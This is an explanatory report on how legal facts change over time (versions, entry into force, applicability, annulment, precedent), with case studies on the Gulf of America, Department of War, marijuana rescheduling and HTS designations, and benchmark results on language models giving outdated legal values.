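Dates are more complicated for laws than for payroll, because a law can exist before it takes effect and can apply to events that happened when it was not in force. De Martim therefore separates three questions about a date T: what the text was on T, whether that text was in force on T, and whether it applied to events on T.

*Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) proposes using a record of events to find the text of a law on a given date. For example, Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution lists social rights, and an amendment added housing on 14 February 2000. The model records this change as an event, with links to the provision that ordered it, the old version of Article 6 that it ended, and the new version that it created. (A pure insertion only creates a version, and a pure repeal only ends one.) The program works out when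 each version started and ended from the events on either side. Someone who asks whether the Constitution listed a right to housing in 1999 gets the 1988 text and can also see which act replaced it. A set of complete snapshots would give the same text, but it would repeat every unchanged article and might not show which act made the change.

Laws commonly enter into force some time after publication. In Italy, the delay is usually 15 days. *A Temporal Data Model and Management System for Normative Texts in XML* (Grandi, Mandreoli and colleagues, 2003) uses a sample law on cereal imports, published on 15 December 1999 and in force from 1 January 2000. The database contains the law only from 10 January, so the law was in force for nine days before it was recorded.

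The same sample shows why applicability needs its own field. A decree replaced one paragraph of the cereal law from 1 June 2000, but the old wording continued to apply to the cases it had already covered. When another law replaced a different paragraph in July 2001, the old wording of that paragraph stopped applying altogether. Both old paragraphs were out of force, but a lawyer with an older case still needed the first.

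As a rule, courts apply the law that was in force at the time of the events, so a court in 2026 may have to apply a provision that parliament repealed in 2024. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes exceptions in which newer provisions apply retroactively, for example to fill a gap in the earlier law or to better protect people's rights. The best-known exception is the rule of the milder criminal law, or *lex mitior*. Suppose someone commits an offence in 2023, when the maximum sentence is five years, and parliament lowers it to two years in 2024. A court sentencing the offender in 2025 may then impose at most two years. If parliament had instead raised the maximum to eight years, the old limit of five would still apply.

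A database therefore can't use a criminal law's dates alone to determine whether it applies. Someone has to compare the old and new penalties and decide which is milder. The answer also depends on the authority, because not every legal system applies the milder penalty. US federal law, for instance, generally preserves the old penalty unless Congress provides otherwise.

The newest document sometimes covers a later year than the one needed. The US tax authorities publish many of the amounts for a tax year in the autumn before it begins, so a program that takes the latest document available on 1 December 2025 will find the amounts for 2026 and may use them for income earned in 2025. When Bae applied the previous year's law to a sample of returns, the tax changed by at least 1% on half of them.

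### A tax that a court annuls

Suppose a country introduces a tax on sales of sugary drinks. The official gazette publishes the law on 10 October 2024 and it enters into force that day, but it applies only to sales from 1 January 2025. (Brazil's constitution requires a delay of this kind for many taxes.) On 15 September 2025 the constitutional court annuls the law with effect from the beginning. The public register first shows the annulment on 22 September.

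| Date of the question | Date it asks about | Was the law in force? | Did it tax a sale made that day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2024 | 1 November 2024 | Yes | No |
| 1 June 2025 | 1 March 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 December 2025 | 1 March 2025 | No | No |

The question "Was it in force on 1 March?" thus has two correct answers. An accountant who said yes in June was right, and the shop had to pay the tax. By December the correct answer is no, and the shop may be able to get its money back.

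Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, treat a legal system as a series of versions, each with its own timeline. They write rₜ@t′ for the content of rule r at time t in the version of the legal system at t′. If r is the drinks tax and t is 1 March 2025, the expression gives the tax when t′ is 1 June and nothing when t′ is 1 December, because the court rewrote the timeline in the later version and left the earlier version unchanged.

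Governatori and Rotolo call this kind of removal annulment. Abrogation usually removes a rule only for the future. If parliament had abrogated the drinks tax on 15 September, the answer given in December about 1 March would still be yes. The viewpoint can also matter after an ordinary amendment. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a top tax rate of 50% is law from 1 January, and the legislature cuts it to 30% on 15 February. An employee who files a return on 20 January is taxed at 50%, and one who files after 15 February is taxed at 30%, even though both returns cover the previous year's income.

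In this notation, t′ denotes a version of the law, while k in the function above denotes a state of a database. The two did not match between 15 and 22 September, when the court had already annulled the tax but the register still showed it. A careful record therefore stores both the date of the ruling and the date the register reflected the ruling.

Some lawyers would object that an unconstitutional law is void from the start, so the accountant's answer in June was a mistake that nobody could yet detect. This dispute doesn't affect the database, which records the law, the ruling and the dates of both. But it matters to anyone who grades the June answer in December. On either view, it would be unfair to treat the accountant as having made up a tax.

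### Which ruling counts

The drinks tax example involved a single ruling by one court. When several courts have ruled on similar facts, the newest decision isn't always the one to follow. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) sets out a logic for finding the right one. It is meant for checking that classifiers, programs that predict whether the plaintiff or the defendant will win, respect earlier rulings in their predictions.

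The model has a list of courts and two relations between them. H(c, c′) means that court c ranks above court c′, and B(c, c′) means that c's decisions bind c′. In common law systems, which rely heavily on precedent, higher courts bind lower ones, and a court may or may not bind itself. An earlier decision can bind a new case if it is relevant to the facts and comes from a court that binds the one deciding the case. It no longer binds if a court with the power to overrule it has done so. A court may also disregard its own earlier decision if that decision was *per incuriam*, meaning that the judges went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so.

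These conditions interact. If the decision that overruled a precedent was itself *per incuriam*, the precedent binds again, so the program has to follow the whole chain of earlier decisions before it can discard any of them.

If binding precedents still conflict, the latest decision of the highest court prevails. More exactly, a binding precedent s is among the best if no other binding precedent comes from a higher court and no later one comes from the same court. The worked example in the paper draws on the civil courts of England and Wales. The High Court has to decide a new case, and six earlier ones are relevant:

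| Case, oldest first | Court | Winner | Effect on the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | Plaintiff | None, because case 3 overruled it |
| 2 | A court below the Supreme Court | Plaintiff | Binding, but from a lower court than case 3 |
| 3 | Supreme Court | Defendant | Binding and decisive |
| 4 | A court below the Supreme Court | Plaintiff | None, because it went against case 3 |
| 5 | A county court | Defendant | None, because county courts don't bind the High Court |
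| 6 | A county court | Plaintiff | None, for the same reason |

The High Court must find for the defendant, although the newest decision went to the plaintiff, as did four of the six overall. A text-based system that favours recent or frequent claims could therefore wrongly find for the plaintiff.

Users of the logic must still make some of the hardest decisions themselves. It doesn't define when an earlier case is relevant, which is often what the lawyers are arguing about, and it returns both outcomes if two equally ranked decisions conflict and neither is later. Di Florio and colleagues present the logic as theory and do not test it on real rulings.

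Rulings can also change what a provision means while its words stay the same. The presumption of innocence in the Brazilian Constitution has had the same text since 1988. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that it allowed imprisonment after a second court had upheld a conviction. The Court reversed itself in 2009 and again in 2016, then returned to its 2009 position in 2019. A database that stored only dated texts would show one version for the whole period. De Martim recommends storing each such ruling as an event, like an amendment. Where two chambers of a court disagree, the database needs parallel entries, each with its own scope.

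### How existing systems store these facts

Legislation databases are strongest on dates. The European Legislation Identifier, a scheme for naming and describing laws online, has separate fields for entry into force and applicability. Brazil's LexML puts the version date in the identifier. For example, an identifier ending in "1988@2000-02-14!art6_cpt" refers to the opening clause of Article 6 as it stood after the housing amendment. Akoma Ntoso, a file format for legal documents, marks amendments inside the text. As de Martim points out, none of the three gives an amendment its own single entry. LexML records it once in the amending law and again in the amended one, so a program has to match the two records by comparing their details.

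South Korea's official law site publishes every historical version of a law, with effective dates. But Bae notes that the current text still includes old transitional clauses at the end, including the one that expired in March 2018. Finding the clause there therefore doesn't show that it still applies.

Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, covers many more kinds of fact. Each statement has a property and a value, such as "head of state" and a person's name, and editors can add references and qualifiers. A qualifier can give a start date, an end date, the jurisdiction in which the statement applies, or the name of someone who disputes it. Editors can also rank a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. A statement naming a former president usually keeps the normal rank because it was true for its period, while the one naming the current president may be preferred. The deprecated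 rank is for errors. This distinction between outdated and mistaken statements is close to the one between "retract" and "correct".

Wikidata's format has room for nearly the whole record, but editors don't have to fill it in. The simplest kind of query returns only the best-ranked values, without their qualifiers, so a program can lose the authority and the dates even when an editor has supplied them. Record time exists only in the edit history, which ordinary queries don't reach. Ranks are also the same for every reader, so if editors rank one government's position on a disputed territory highest, they have in effect chosen an authority for everyone who runs a simple query.

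Map suppliers have had to deal with this last problem because they must draw each border somewhere. Natural Earth, a free map dataset, draws borders by default according to who controls the land, but it also offers versions that follow particular governments' positions. Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to app developers, attaches a "worldview" code to disputed borders, and the developer picks which worldview to display. The Indian worldview shows all of Kashmir inside India. Google Maps also varies some labels by the user's country.

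These map files record whose position a border reflects, but they usually show only current positions, so a user can't look up where India placed the border in 1960. They also depend on the supplier's reading of each government's position, and they cover only the governments the supplier chose to include.

### The costs of keeping such records

People who know the law have to fill in the fields and keep them up to date as amendments and rulings arrive. De Martim accepts this extra work, arguing that systems built with less effort leave users to deal with the consequences of their errors. The argument is convincing for drug schedules and tax law but weaker for casual questions, where de Martim allows that ordinary search may be good enough.

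Simpler records are sometimes enough. Fowler advises against full bitemporal storage if the only aim is to explain an old bill, because the company can save the calculation when it sends the bill. A chatbot's operator could save the date of each answer and the passages behind it. That would explain a wrong answer about gabapentin in Michigan, but it wouldn't help the next user who asks what the law was in 2019.

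Some facts have no official register to copy. For example, no international body keeps a binding list of which states recognise which others. When recognition is tacit, the start of the valid time may be a range of months, and a database that requires an exact day will push editors to invent one. Entries may also lack a record time, and *post-graph-rag* treats such an entry as if it had always been in the system. This keeps old entries usable, but an auditor may wrongly conclude that the system had the information when it gave an earlier answer.

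An authority can also end a rule without saying so, by passing an incompatible one. De Martim argues that a program should wait for a competent body to recognise such a repeal, or flag the conflict for a lawyer, rather than infer the repeal itself.

Even a clause with an exact date can be unclear. Korean lawyers can read the 2014 transitional clause to mean that a firm above the new ceilings lost its status as soon as the clause expired on 31 March 2018, or that it kept its status for a further three-year grace period. The readings gave different results in 189 firm-years. In 130 of these, the firms' disclosures matched the first reading, which is Bae's. This is decent evidence of what firms did, but it doesn't settle what the clause requires, since a common practice can be legally mistaken.

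Some legal conditions don't fit into dated fields. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations to remain entitled to carry them out, but their entitlement also depends on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about their forecasts. In the decisions that Bae examined, the share of sites below the threshold that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%. By the end, a program that stored only the threshold and its dates would have been wrong about most of these sites.

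Nobody can enter a valid time for the Equal Rights Amendment without deciding whether the ratification deadline was binding. A database can still store the states' votes, the Archivist's refusal to publish the amendment and each court ruling as dated events, and mark the valid time as disputed. A program that has to return true or false would need to follow a particular court, and should name that court in its answer.

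## Four official acts traced through the public record

Most declared facts have a clearer paper trail than the Equal Rights Amendment, but readers still have to work out which stage an official act has reached. At the proposal stage, an agency has published a draft or a legislator has introduced a bill, but the law has not changed. Later the responsible official signs a text, which might not take effect that day. An American regulation is final once the agency issues it as its decision, though a court can still strike it down, and it comes into force on its effective date. Headlines use "renames" or "reschedules" for any of these stages, so a language model that learns from them can easily report a plan as law.

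### Gulf of Mexico or Gulf of America

President Trump signed Executive Order 14172 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily gazette, published it on 31 January. (The gazette's free web version carries a notice that it is not an official legal edition, so a careful lawyer would check the PDF.)

In section 4(a), Trump praised the gulf as a whole and directed "that it officially be renamed the Gulf of America". The working instruction, in section 4(b), covers a smaller area. There he told the Secretary of the Interior to rename "the U.S. Continental Shelf area" that runs from the coasts of five states out to the sea boundary with Mexico and Cuba. On that wording, the waters off Veracruz and Havana keep their old name. The White House proclamation *Gulf of America Day, 2025* (2025) repeated the narrower limits three weeks later.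 But section 4(b) also requires the Secretary to remove every reference to the Gulf of Mexico from the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), the federal register of place names, so a federal employee would not find a separate name there for the southern part of the gulf.

The federal government adopted the new name in steps. Within days of the order, the Interior Department announced the change as "effective immediately for federal use", although staff were still working on the register, NPR's *Who will call it the Gulf of America?* reports. On 7 February the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, directed the US Board on Geographic Names to rename the gulf immediately, according to USGS's *Gulf of America*. GNIS showed the new name by 10 February. The gulf's federal name on 1 February is therefore debatable. The board sets names only for the federal government, so newspapers, schools and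 map companies could choose for themselves.

Google waited for the register to be updated and began changing its map labels on 10 February. Where official names differ between countries, Google Maps shows users in those countries their own official name and shows everyone else both. Users in the United States see "Gulf of America", users in Mexico see "Gulf of Mexico", and users elsewhere see "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)". On a phone, Google works out the country from the operating system, using data such as the SIM card, the network and the language and region settings. On the web, it uses the region in the user's search settings or the device's location. NPR notes that Google already treated the Sea of Japan this way, labelling it the East Sea for users in South Korea.

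The rule is predictable, and it spares Google from judging each dispute. But it takes the reader's country as a stand-in for the authority that matters to the reader, and the two can differ. A student in Texas who is translating a Mexican fishing permit sees only the American name. Readers in the two countries that disagree also get no sign of the disagreement, while a reader in France does. And the American label covers the whole gulf, which is more than section 4(b) renamed. (Whether a chatbot should follow its user's location is a wider question than map labels.)

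Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, objected in a letter to Google. She argued that under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country's sovereignty extends only 12 nautical miles from its coast, so the United States could rename only that strip. The geographer David Rain doubted that the argument would succeed, since the United States has never ratified the convention. The argument is also weak because a government doesn't need sovereignty over a sea to decide what its own officials will call it. It is stronger against the view that the American order settles the name for other countries.

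The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms follow, based its naming decisions on territory. The same executive order restored the name Mount McKinley to the Alaskan peak that the federal government had called Denali since 2015. According to Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, the AP accepted that change because the mountain "lies solely in the United States" and Trump had the authority to rename it. The AP kept "Gulf of Mexico" because the gulf had been called that for more than 400 years and the AP has readers around the world, but it told writers to acknowledge the new name.

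That is a sensible rule for a publisher with international readers, but it doesn't always identify a single authority. The mountain also lies entirely within Alaska, and the state has called it Denali since 1975. The executive order did not rename the surrounding Denali National Park and Preserve, so a model that replaced "Denali" everywhere would get the park's name wrong.

The White House barred AP reporters from two events over the gulf's name. Poynter reported that the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended this by calling it "a fact" that the water off Louisiana's coast is called the Gulf of America. She was correct about the federal name, and that water is within the limits of section 4(b). But the federal name gave the AP no reason to change its usage, because the AP is not a federal agency.

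| Name | Authority | Scope | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of America | US Board on Geographic Names | Federal use, for the US continental shelf area | 7–10 February 2025 | No end date | Executive Order 14172 and Burgum's order |
| Gulf of Mexico | Government of Mexico | Mexico | 1607, according to Sheinbaum | No end date | Sheinbaum's public statements |

A correct answer in December 2026 is that Mexico and most of the world call this body of water the Gulf of Mexico, and that the US government has called it the Gulf of America since February 2025. If the user is filling in a federal form, the model should add that the form requires "Gulf of America".

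A system that treated the name as a natural fact would look for a single correct name. It would reply "It is now the Gulf of America" or "There is no such place as the Gulf of America", depending on which claim was more common in its training data.

### Department of Defense or Department of War

Trump signed Executive Order 14347, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), on 5 September 2025. In it he wrote that the Department of Defense "should once again be known as the Department of War", but the order authorises the new name only as an "additional secondary title" for use in official correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and executive-branch documents that are not statutes. Statutory references to the Department of Defense "shall remain controlling until changed subsequently by the law", so any power that a law gives to the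 Secretary of Defense still belongs to that office.

Much of the other evidence suggests that the legal name did change. The department's own news story was headlined *Trump Renames DOD to Department of War* and added "as a secondary title" only in its first sentence. Soon after the signing, the Pentagon moved its website to war.gov and replaced references to the Department of Defense across the site, according to Roll Call's *Trump unveils ‘Department of War’ — but Hill may have a say*. Trump told reporters there was "a question" about whether Congress had to act. Even the order uses both names, authorising the "Secretary of Defense" to use the new title and, a few lines later, requiring the "Secretary of War" to send the President a plan for making the change permanent. A program that trusted official websites over other sources would probably conclude that the department had a new legal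 name.

Several proposals to change the law followed. On 16 September 2025 a congressman introduced the *Restoring the United States Department of War Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which went to a committee. Bills are called acts and open with "Be it enacted" from the day they are introduced, so neither the title nor those words show that a bill has become law. In April 2026 the department itself asked Congress for the change, which would involve almost 7,600 alterations to federal law, according to The Washington Times (2026).

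On 22 July the House passed its annual defence bill, which includes the new name, by 216 votes to 212, as Freking reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (2026). A Senate committee approved its own version by 18 votes to 9. EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026) describes both versions. Under the House text, every mention of the Department of Defense in federal laws, regulations, maps and records would count as a mention of the Department of War. The Senate text has a similar clause and would also rewrite particular provisions of the US Code, the main collection of federal statutes. Such a clause makes thousands of separate edits less urgent, but it would leave the former name in many old documents, and readers would have to know about the clause to interpret them.

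On 26 October the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, was still urging lawmakers to keep the provision in the final bill. Congress had not finished the bill by 3 December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering adding stricter chip export controls to it. The renaming therefore remains a proposal that one chamber has passed.

The phrase "once again" oversimplifies the history. Congress created a War Department in 1789, but the National Security Act of 1947 turned it into the Department of the Army. The body that took the name Department of Defense in 1949 was a new organisation set above the separate services. If a user asks what the Department of Defense was called in 1940, an AI system should answer that it did not yet exist.

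| Name | Authority | Scope | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Congress | Statutes and whatever depends on them | 1949 | No end date | Federal statutes, confirmed by Executive Order 14347 |
| Department of War | President | Secondary title in correspondence, public statements, ceremonies and non-statutory documents | 5 September 2025 | No end date | Executive Order 14347 |

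The department's legal name is still the Department of Defense. Since September 2025, an executive order has let officials call it the Department of War, as they do on its website. The House voted in July 2026 to make the new name the legal one, but no such law exists yet.

A system that assumes a thing has one name at a time will probably answer that the Department of Defense was renamed the Department of War in September 2025. An older model, whose training data ended before that September's order, may instead label "Department of War" a mistake. It would be right that the legal name is still the Department of Defense, but only because its training data didn't include the order.

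An undated web page can mislead more subtly. USAFacts' *Department of Defense or Department of War* correctly explains the two names and adds that neither the House nor the Senate has passed a bill to change the official one. The House passed one on 22 July 2026. A model that retrieved the page in December would still get the name right but would misreport the stage of the legislation.

### Marijuana in the United States

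Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and has long included marijuana. Schedule III contains drugs that doctors may prescribe, such as ketamine. In 2026 the federal government moved some marijuana to Schedule III while a proposal to move the rest was still pending, and many reports treat the two as a single action.

The Justice Department's wider proposal, to transfer all marijuana to Schedule III, came first, on 21 May 2024. The DEA planned a hearing for that December, but the judge suspended the proceedings in January 2025 and later retired. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to complete the process as quickly as the law allowed. The DEA then cancelled the old hearing and announced a new one in notices that the Federal Register (2026) published on 28 April.

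On the same day, the gazette published a final rule that did not come out of that process, although someone who finds the 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule may naturally assume that it did. When a treaty requires the United States to control a drug, federal law lets the Attorney General skip the usual findings and procedures and place the drug in whichever schedule best carries out the treaty. The DEA used this power to put two categories in Schedule III: FDA-approved products containing marijuana, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence. Any other marijuana stayed in Schedule I.

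| Stage | FDA-approved and state-licensed medical marijuana | Other marijuana |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Only as part of the 2024 proposal for all marijuana | 21 May 2024 |
| Signature of a final rule | 22 April 2026 | None |
| Publication of a final rule | 28 April 2026 | None |
| Entry into force | 28 April 2026 | None |
| What happens next | The appeals court rules on the challenges | The judge makes a recommendation and the agency decides |

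The rule's title is also misleading because it mentions only FDA-approved products. State-licensed marijuana, which matters to far more businesses, appears only in the summary and the text, so a retrieval system that ranked documents by title could miss the rule.

Lawyers disagreed even about when the rule took effect. Two law firms' posts, Saul Ewing's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026) and Duane Morris' *Relief, Finally?*, give the date as 22 April. The Justice Department had encouraged this reading by announcing an order "immediately placing" the products in Schedule III. But the rule, signed on 22 April, took effect on 28 April. The six days could matter to someone who shipped medical marijuana on 25 April. A model that gives 22 April as the effective date is repeating an error from respectable sources, since that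 date was never correct.

The final rule still faced legal challenges. On 22 May, Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it (*Petition for Review*, 2026). A drug-testing trade group and a pharmaceutical company asked the court to suspend the rule during the litigation. On 9 September the judges refused because the challengers had not met the "stringent requirements" for a suspension (Angell, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*, 2026). That ruling kept the rule in force without deciding whether it was lawful. On 24 November opponents filed a brief calling the rule an "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*, 2026). If they win, medical marijuana could return to Schedule I.

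The next day, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules* (Angell, 2026) reported that a court had stopped the DEA from enforcing new restrictions on medical marijuana companies seeking federal registration. Businesses had asked for the order. The court left the companies' products in Schedule III, but a system that read only the headline might report that it had suspended the rescheduling.

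The hearing on the rest of the proposal was due to open on 29 June, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page has transcripts for 11 days of it. Opponents asked to reopen the hearing after a government watchdog questioned how federal agencies schedule drugs. The judge, Derek Julius, refused but allowed more briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). The parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). Julius's decision will only be a recommendation, so a headline such as "Judge backs Schedule III" would not mean the law had changed.

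Forty states allow medical marijuana, by the DEA's count, and some also let adults buy it for recreation. A Colorado shop can legally sell recreational marijuana under state law while federal law still treats it as a Schedule I drug. If the shop's owner also holds a medical licence, identical flowers from the same farm can be in different federal schedules depending on which licence covers them. The schedule affects taxes because federal law denies ordinary business deductions to companies that trade in Schedule I or II drugs. The DEA expects that medical licensees will no longer be subject to that rule, and it encouraged the Treasury to consider relief for earlier years too.

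Federal law excludes hemp from the definition of marijuana. Until November 2026, a plant or product counted as hemp if it contained no more than 0.3% delta-9-THC, the main intoxicating compound. Congress had passed a law to count all forms of THC from 12 November, so a product could change from hemp to marijuana overnight without any decision by the DEA.

The United Nations drug schedules have labels similar to those in US law, but the labels mean different things. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 lists cannabis in its Schedule I. The treaty's strictest list is Schedule IV, which repeats some Schedule I drugs to add further restrictions, whereas Schedule IV in US law is milder than Schedule III. So when the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs removed cannabis from the treaty's Schedule IV in 2020, cannabis remained in its Schedule I. Delta-9-THC also appears in Schedule II of a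 second treaty, the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971. The DEA's lawyers tried to prevent confusion by writing "Schedule I" for the 1961 treaty and "schedule I" for the American list, but converting the text to lower case removes the distinction.

| Status | Authority | Scope | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule III | US Justice Department and DEA | FDA-approved products and marijuana under a state medical licence | 28 April 2026 | No end date; challenge pending | Final rule of April 2026 |
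| Schedule I | Congress and DEA | Other marijuana under federal law | Before 2026 | No end date; proposal pending | Final rule of April 2026 |
| Legal for medical use | Forty states | Licensed businesses and qualifying patients in each state | Varies, from 1996 in California | Varies | State laws |
| Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | United Nations | Countries that have joined the treaty | Before 2026 | No end date | Single Convention |

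In December 2026 a model should answer that most marijuana is still in Schedule I under US federal law. FDA-approved products and marijuana under a state medical licence have been in Schedule III since 28 April 2026, and opponents are challenging that change in court. A proposal to move the rest is pending. State law may allow sales that federal law prohibits.

A system that assumed a drug has one schedule, as it has one chemical structure, would answer "Marijuana is a Schedule III drug" or "Marijuana is a Schedule I drug". The first answer could lead a recreational shop to claim tax deductions that the law denies it, and the second could lead a medical shop to miss deductions it may now take.

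### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. It grew out of the al-Nusrah Front, once al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, and took its present name in January 2017. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president, and the group announced its dissolution in January 2025.

All three registers listed HTS as another name for an organisation that was already on them. The British government did so first, with an order of May 2017 that treated HTS as another name for al-Qaeda. The US State Department added the name to its entry for the al-Nusrah Front on 31 May 2018. The UN Security Council's sanctions committee for Islamic State and al-Qaeda made a similar change on 5 June 2018. The al-Nusrah entries date from May 2014, so a program that reads the date at the top of the entry could record that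 the United States listed HTS almost three years before the name existed. But a lawyer might say that the organisation itself had been on the list since 2014 under its older name.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the revocation of HTS's American designation on 23 June 2025, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 8 July. Britain removed HTS from its list of banned terrorist organisations in October 2025. In November the Security Council adopted resolution 2799, which took al-Sharaa and his interior minister off the UN sanctions list but left HTS on it. On 1 September 2025, therefore, HTS was off the American list of foreign terrorist organisations but still on the British and UN lists.

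Removal from one list does not end every restriction. British regulations automatically freeze the assets of groups on the UN's list, so the October decision did not by itself unfreeze HTS's money in Britain. American law also preserves cases about earlier conduct when the State Department revokes a designation. Someone who knowingly gave HTS material support in 2024 could still face prosecution after the designation ended in July 2025.

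| Authority | Scope | HTS listed from | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Foreign terrorist organisations under US law | 31 May 2018 | 8 July 2025 | State Department notices |
| British government | Banned organisations under UK terrorism law | May 2017 | October 2025 | Orders under the Terrorism Act 2000 |
| UN Security Council | Sanctions that UN members must apply | 5 June 2018 | Still listed after resolution 2799 of November 2025; needs a check on the day | The UN sanctions list |

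The answer should first say that the United States took HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organisations in July 2025 and that Britain took it off its own list in October. In November, the UN removed al-Sharaa from its sanctions list but kept HTS on it. Because the sanctions committee can remove an entry at any time, a model should check the current UN list before telling a bank or charity whether HTS is still on it, and should give the date of the version it used.

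A system that treated terrorist status as a property of the group itself would reply "HTS is a terrorist organisation" or "HTS is no longer a terrorist organisation". Like the bare sentence about Hezbollah, either reply could be mistaken for the speaker's own judgement. The second also suggests that the three authorities acted together.

### From cases to error rates

These cases show which mistakes are possible and which documents could cause them, but not how often language models make those mistakes. Famous disputes may be unusually easy for models, since thousands of articles explain that the gulf has two names, while few mention that Michigan stopped controlling gabapentin. All four cases also involve American authorities, so they provide little evidence about countries whose official records are harder to find online.

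The dates of these acts make good test questions. An experimenter could ask a model whether HTS was a banned organisation in Britain on 1 September 2025, then ask the same about 1 December 2025, and see whether the answer changes from yes to no. Measuring how often models fail would require putting many such questions, including obscure ones, to several models.

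## Experiments on which version of a rule models give

Norwegian law contains many numbers that change on known dates, such as tax rates, student grants and the "basic amount" from which the state calculates pensions. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) turned 916 dated values into questions for language models. Each question names a rule and a date and asks for the amount, percentage or age limit that applied. The models answered from memory. Many of the numbers are obscure, as Michigan's gabapentin rules are.

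A program extracted the values from the open data of Lovdata, a publisher of Norwegian law, together with the earlier and later values of each rule. This dated history lets the scorer separate kinds of error. Suppose a grant was 1,000 kroner in 2023, 1,100 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, and the question is about 2024:

| Reply | How the scorer classes it |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | Correct |
| 1,000 | Outdated |
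| 1,200 | Wrong, a later value |
| 1,150 | Wrong, not in the history |
| A refusal, or two numbers | Uninterpretable |

An answer key with only the figure 1,100 would lump the last four replies together.

Some of Nicolaysen's histories start late because the program could not read the earliest versions cleanly. A reply that is not in the history may therefore match a missing version, so the count of such replies is an upper limit on invented answers. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, when they checked models' answers about coaches, company chairs and heads of government against Wikidata. A name with no match could be made up, or it could belong to someone Wikidata's editors had left out. An outdated answer could also be counted as correct, because in 234 of the 880 questions that Nicolaysen kept for the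 main analysis, an earlier value happens to equal the right one.

Five models took the first test, in October 2026:

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |
| NB-Llama 8B | 8.5% | 1.2% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| NorMistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

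Opus 5.5 gave 57 outdated values and 408 wrong values, of which 49 belonged to a later date and 359 were not in the history. Even if some of the 359 were old values from before the histories began, the model probably invented values much more often than it gave outdated ones on this test. It answered 70.8% of questions about percentages correctly, compared with 32.9% of those about amounts in kroner, perhaps because there are fewer plausible percentages.

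The low scores at the bottom of the table have different causes. Haiku 4.5 mostly declined to answer. In a random sample of 30 of its uninterpretable replies, all were refusals. Some of NB-Llama's replies contained a value in a format the scorer could not read. A refusal is unhelpful, but it is less likely than a confident wrong number to cause an error on a tax return.

Elbadry and colleagues found some evidence that outdated and invented answers also differ inside a model. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models at the moment each began to name an officeholder. Shown one outdated and one unmatched answer, the classifier could tell which was which 89–99% of the time, depending on the model. (It may partly have picked up how familiar the names were, since former officeholders tend to be better documented than wrong guesses.)

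### Whether the knowledge cutoff matters

A model will probably give outdated values for rules that changed after its knowledge cutoff, but Nicolaysen got too few usable answers in the first test to measure this. Among the questions suited to the comparison, only one concerned a value that took effect after Opus 5.5's stated cutoff of June 2026. For Haiku 4.5, 56 questions concerned values that took effect after its cutoff, but it gave no usable answer to any of them.

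A second run used the same questions on mostly older models, so more of the changes came after their cutoffs. Nicolaysen published the hypotheses and analysis plan before making any calls, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. The comparison included five models, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. They gave 115 readable answers about values from after their cutoffs and 1,877 about earlier ones. The share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for values from after the cutoff, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 28.9.

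One of the planned checks casts doubt on that figure. Questions about values from after the cutoff had more distinct old values, roughly 8 to 10 on average against about 6 for the other questions, so a model guessing a plausible number was more likely to match one of them and be scored as outdated. The check therefore counted an answer as outdated only if it matched the most recent value that differed from the correct one, which left every question with a single target. The difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7. That interval includes zero, but it also includes 10 points, which Nicolaysen had named in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about.

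The check may be too strict, though. A model with a cutoff in August 2025 may have seen very little about that year's figures. Asked for a rate in 2026, it might give the one for 2024, and the check would ignore this outdated answer because the 2025 rate came in between. The effect remained in the other planned checks, including one that compared the new values only with those from the two years before the cutoff (8.5 points). Nicolaysen still declines to call the result robust, which seems right, because the 17.8-point effect may well reflect both recall of old rules and luck, and 115 answers are too few to separate them.

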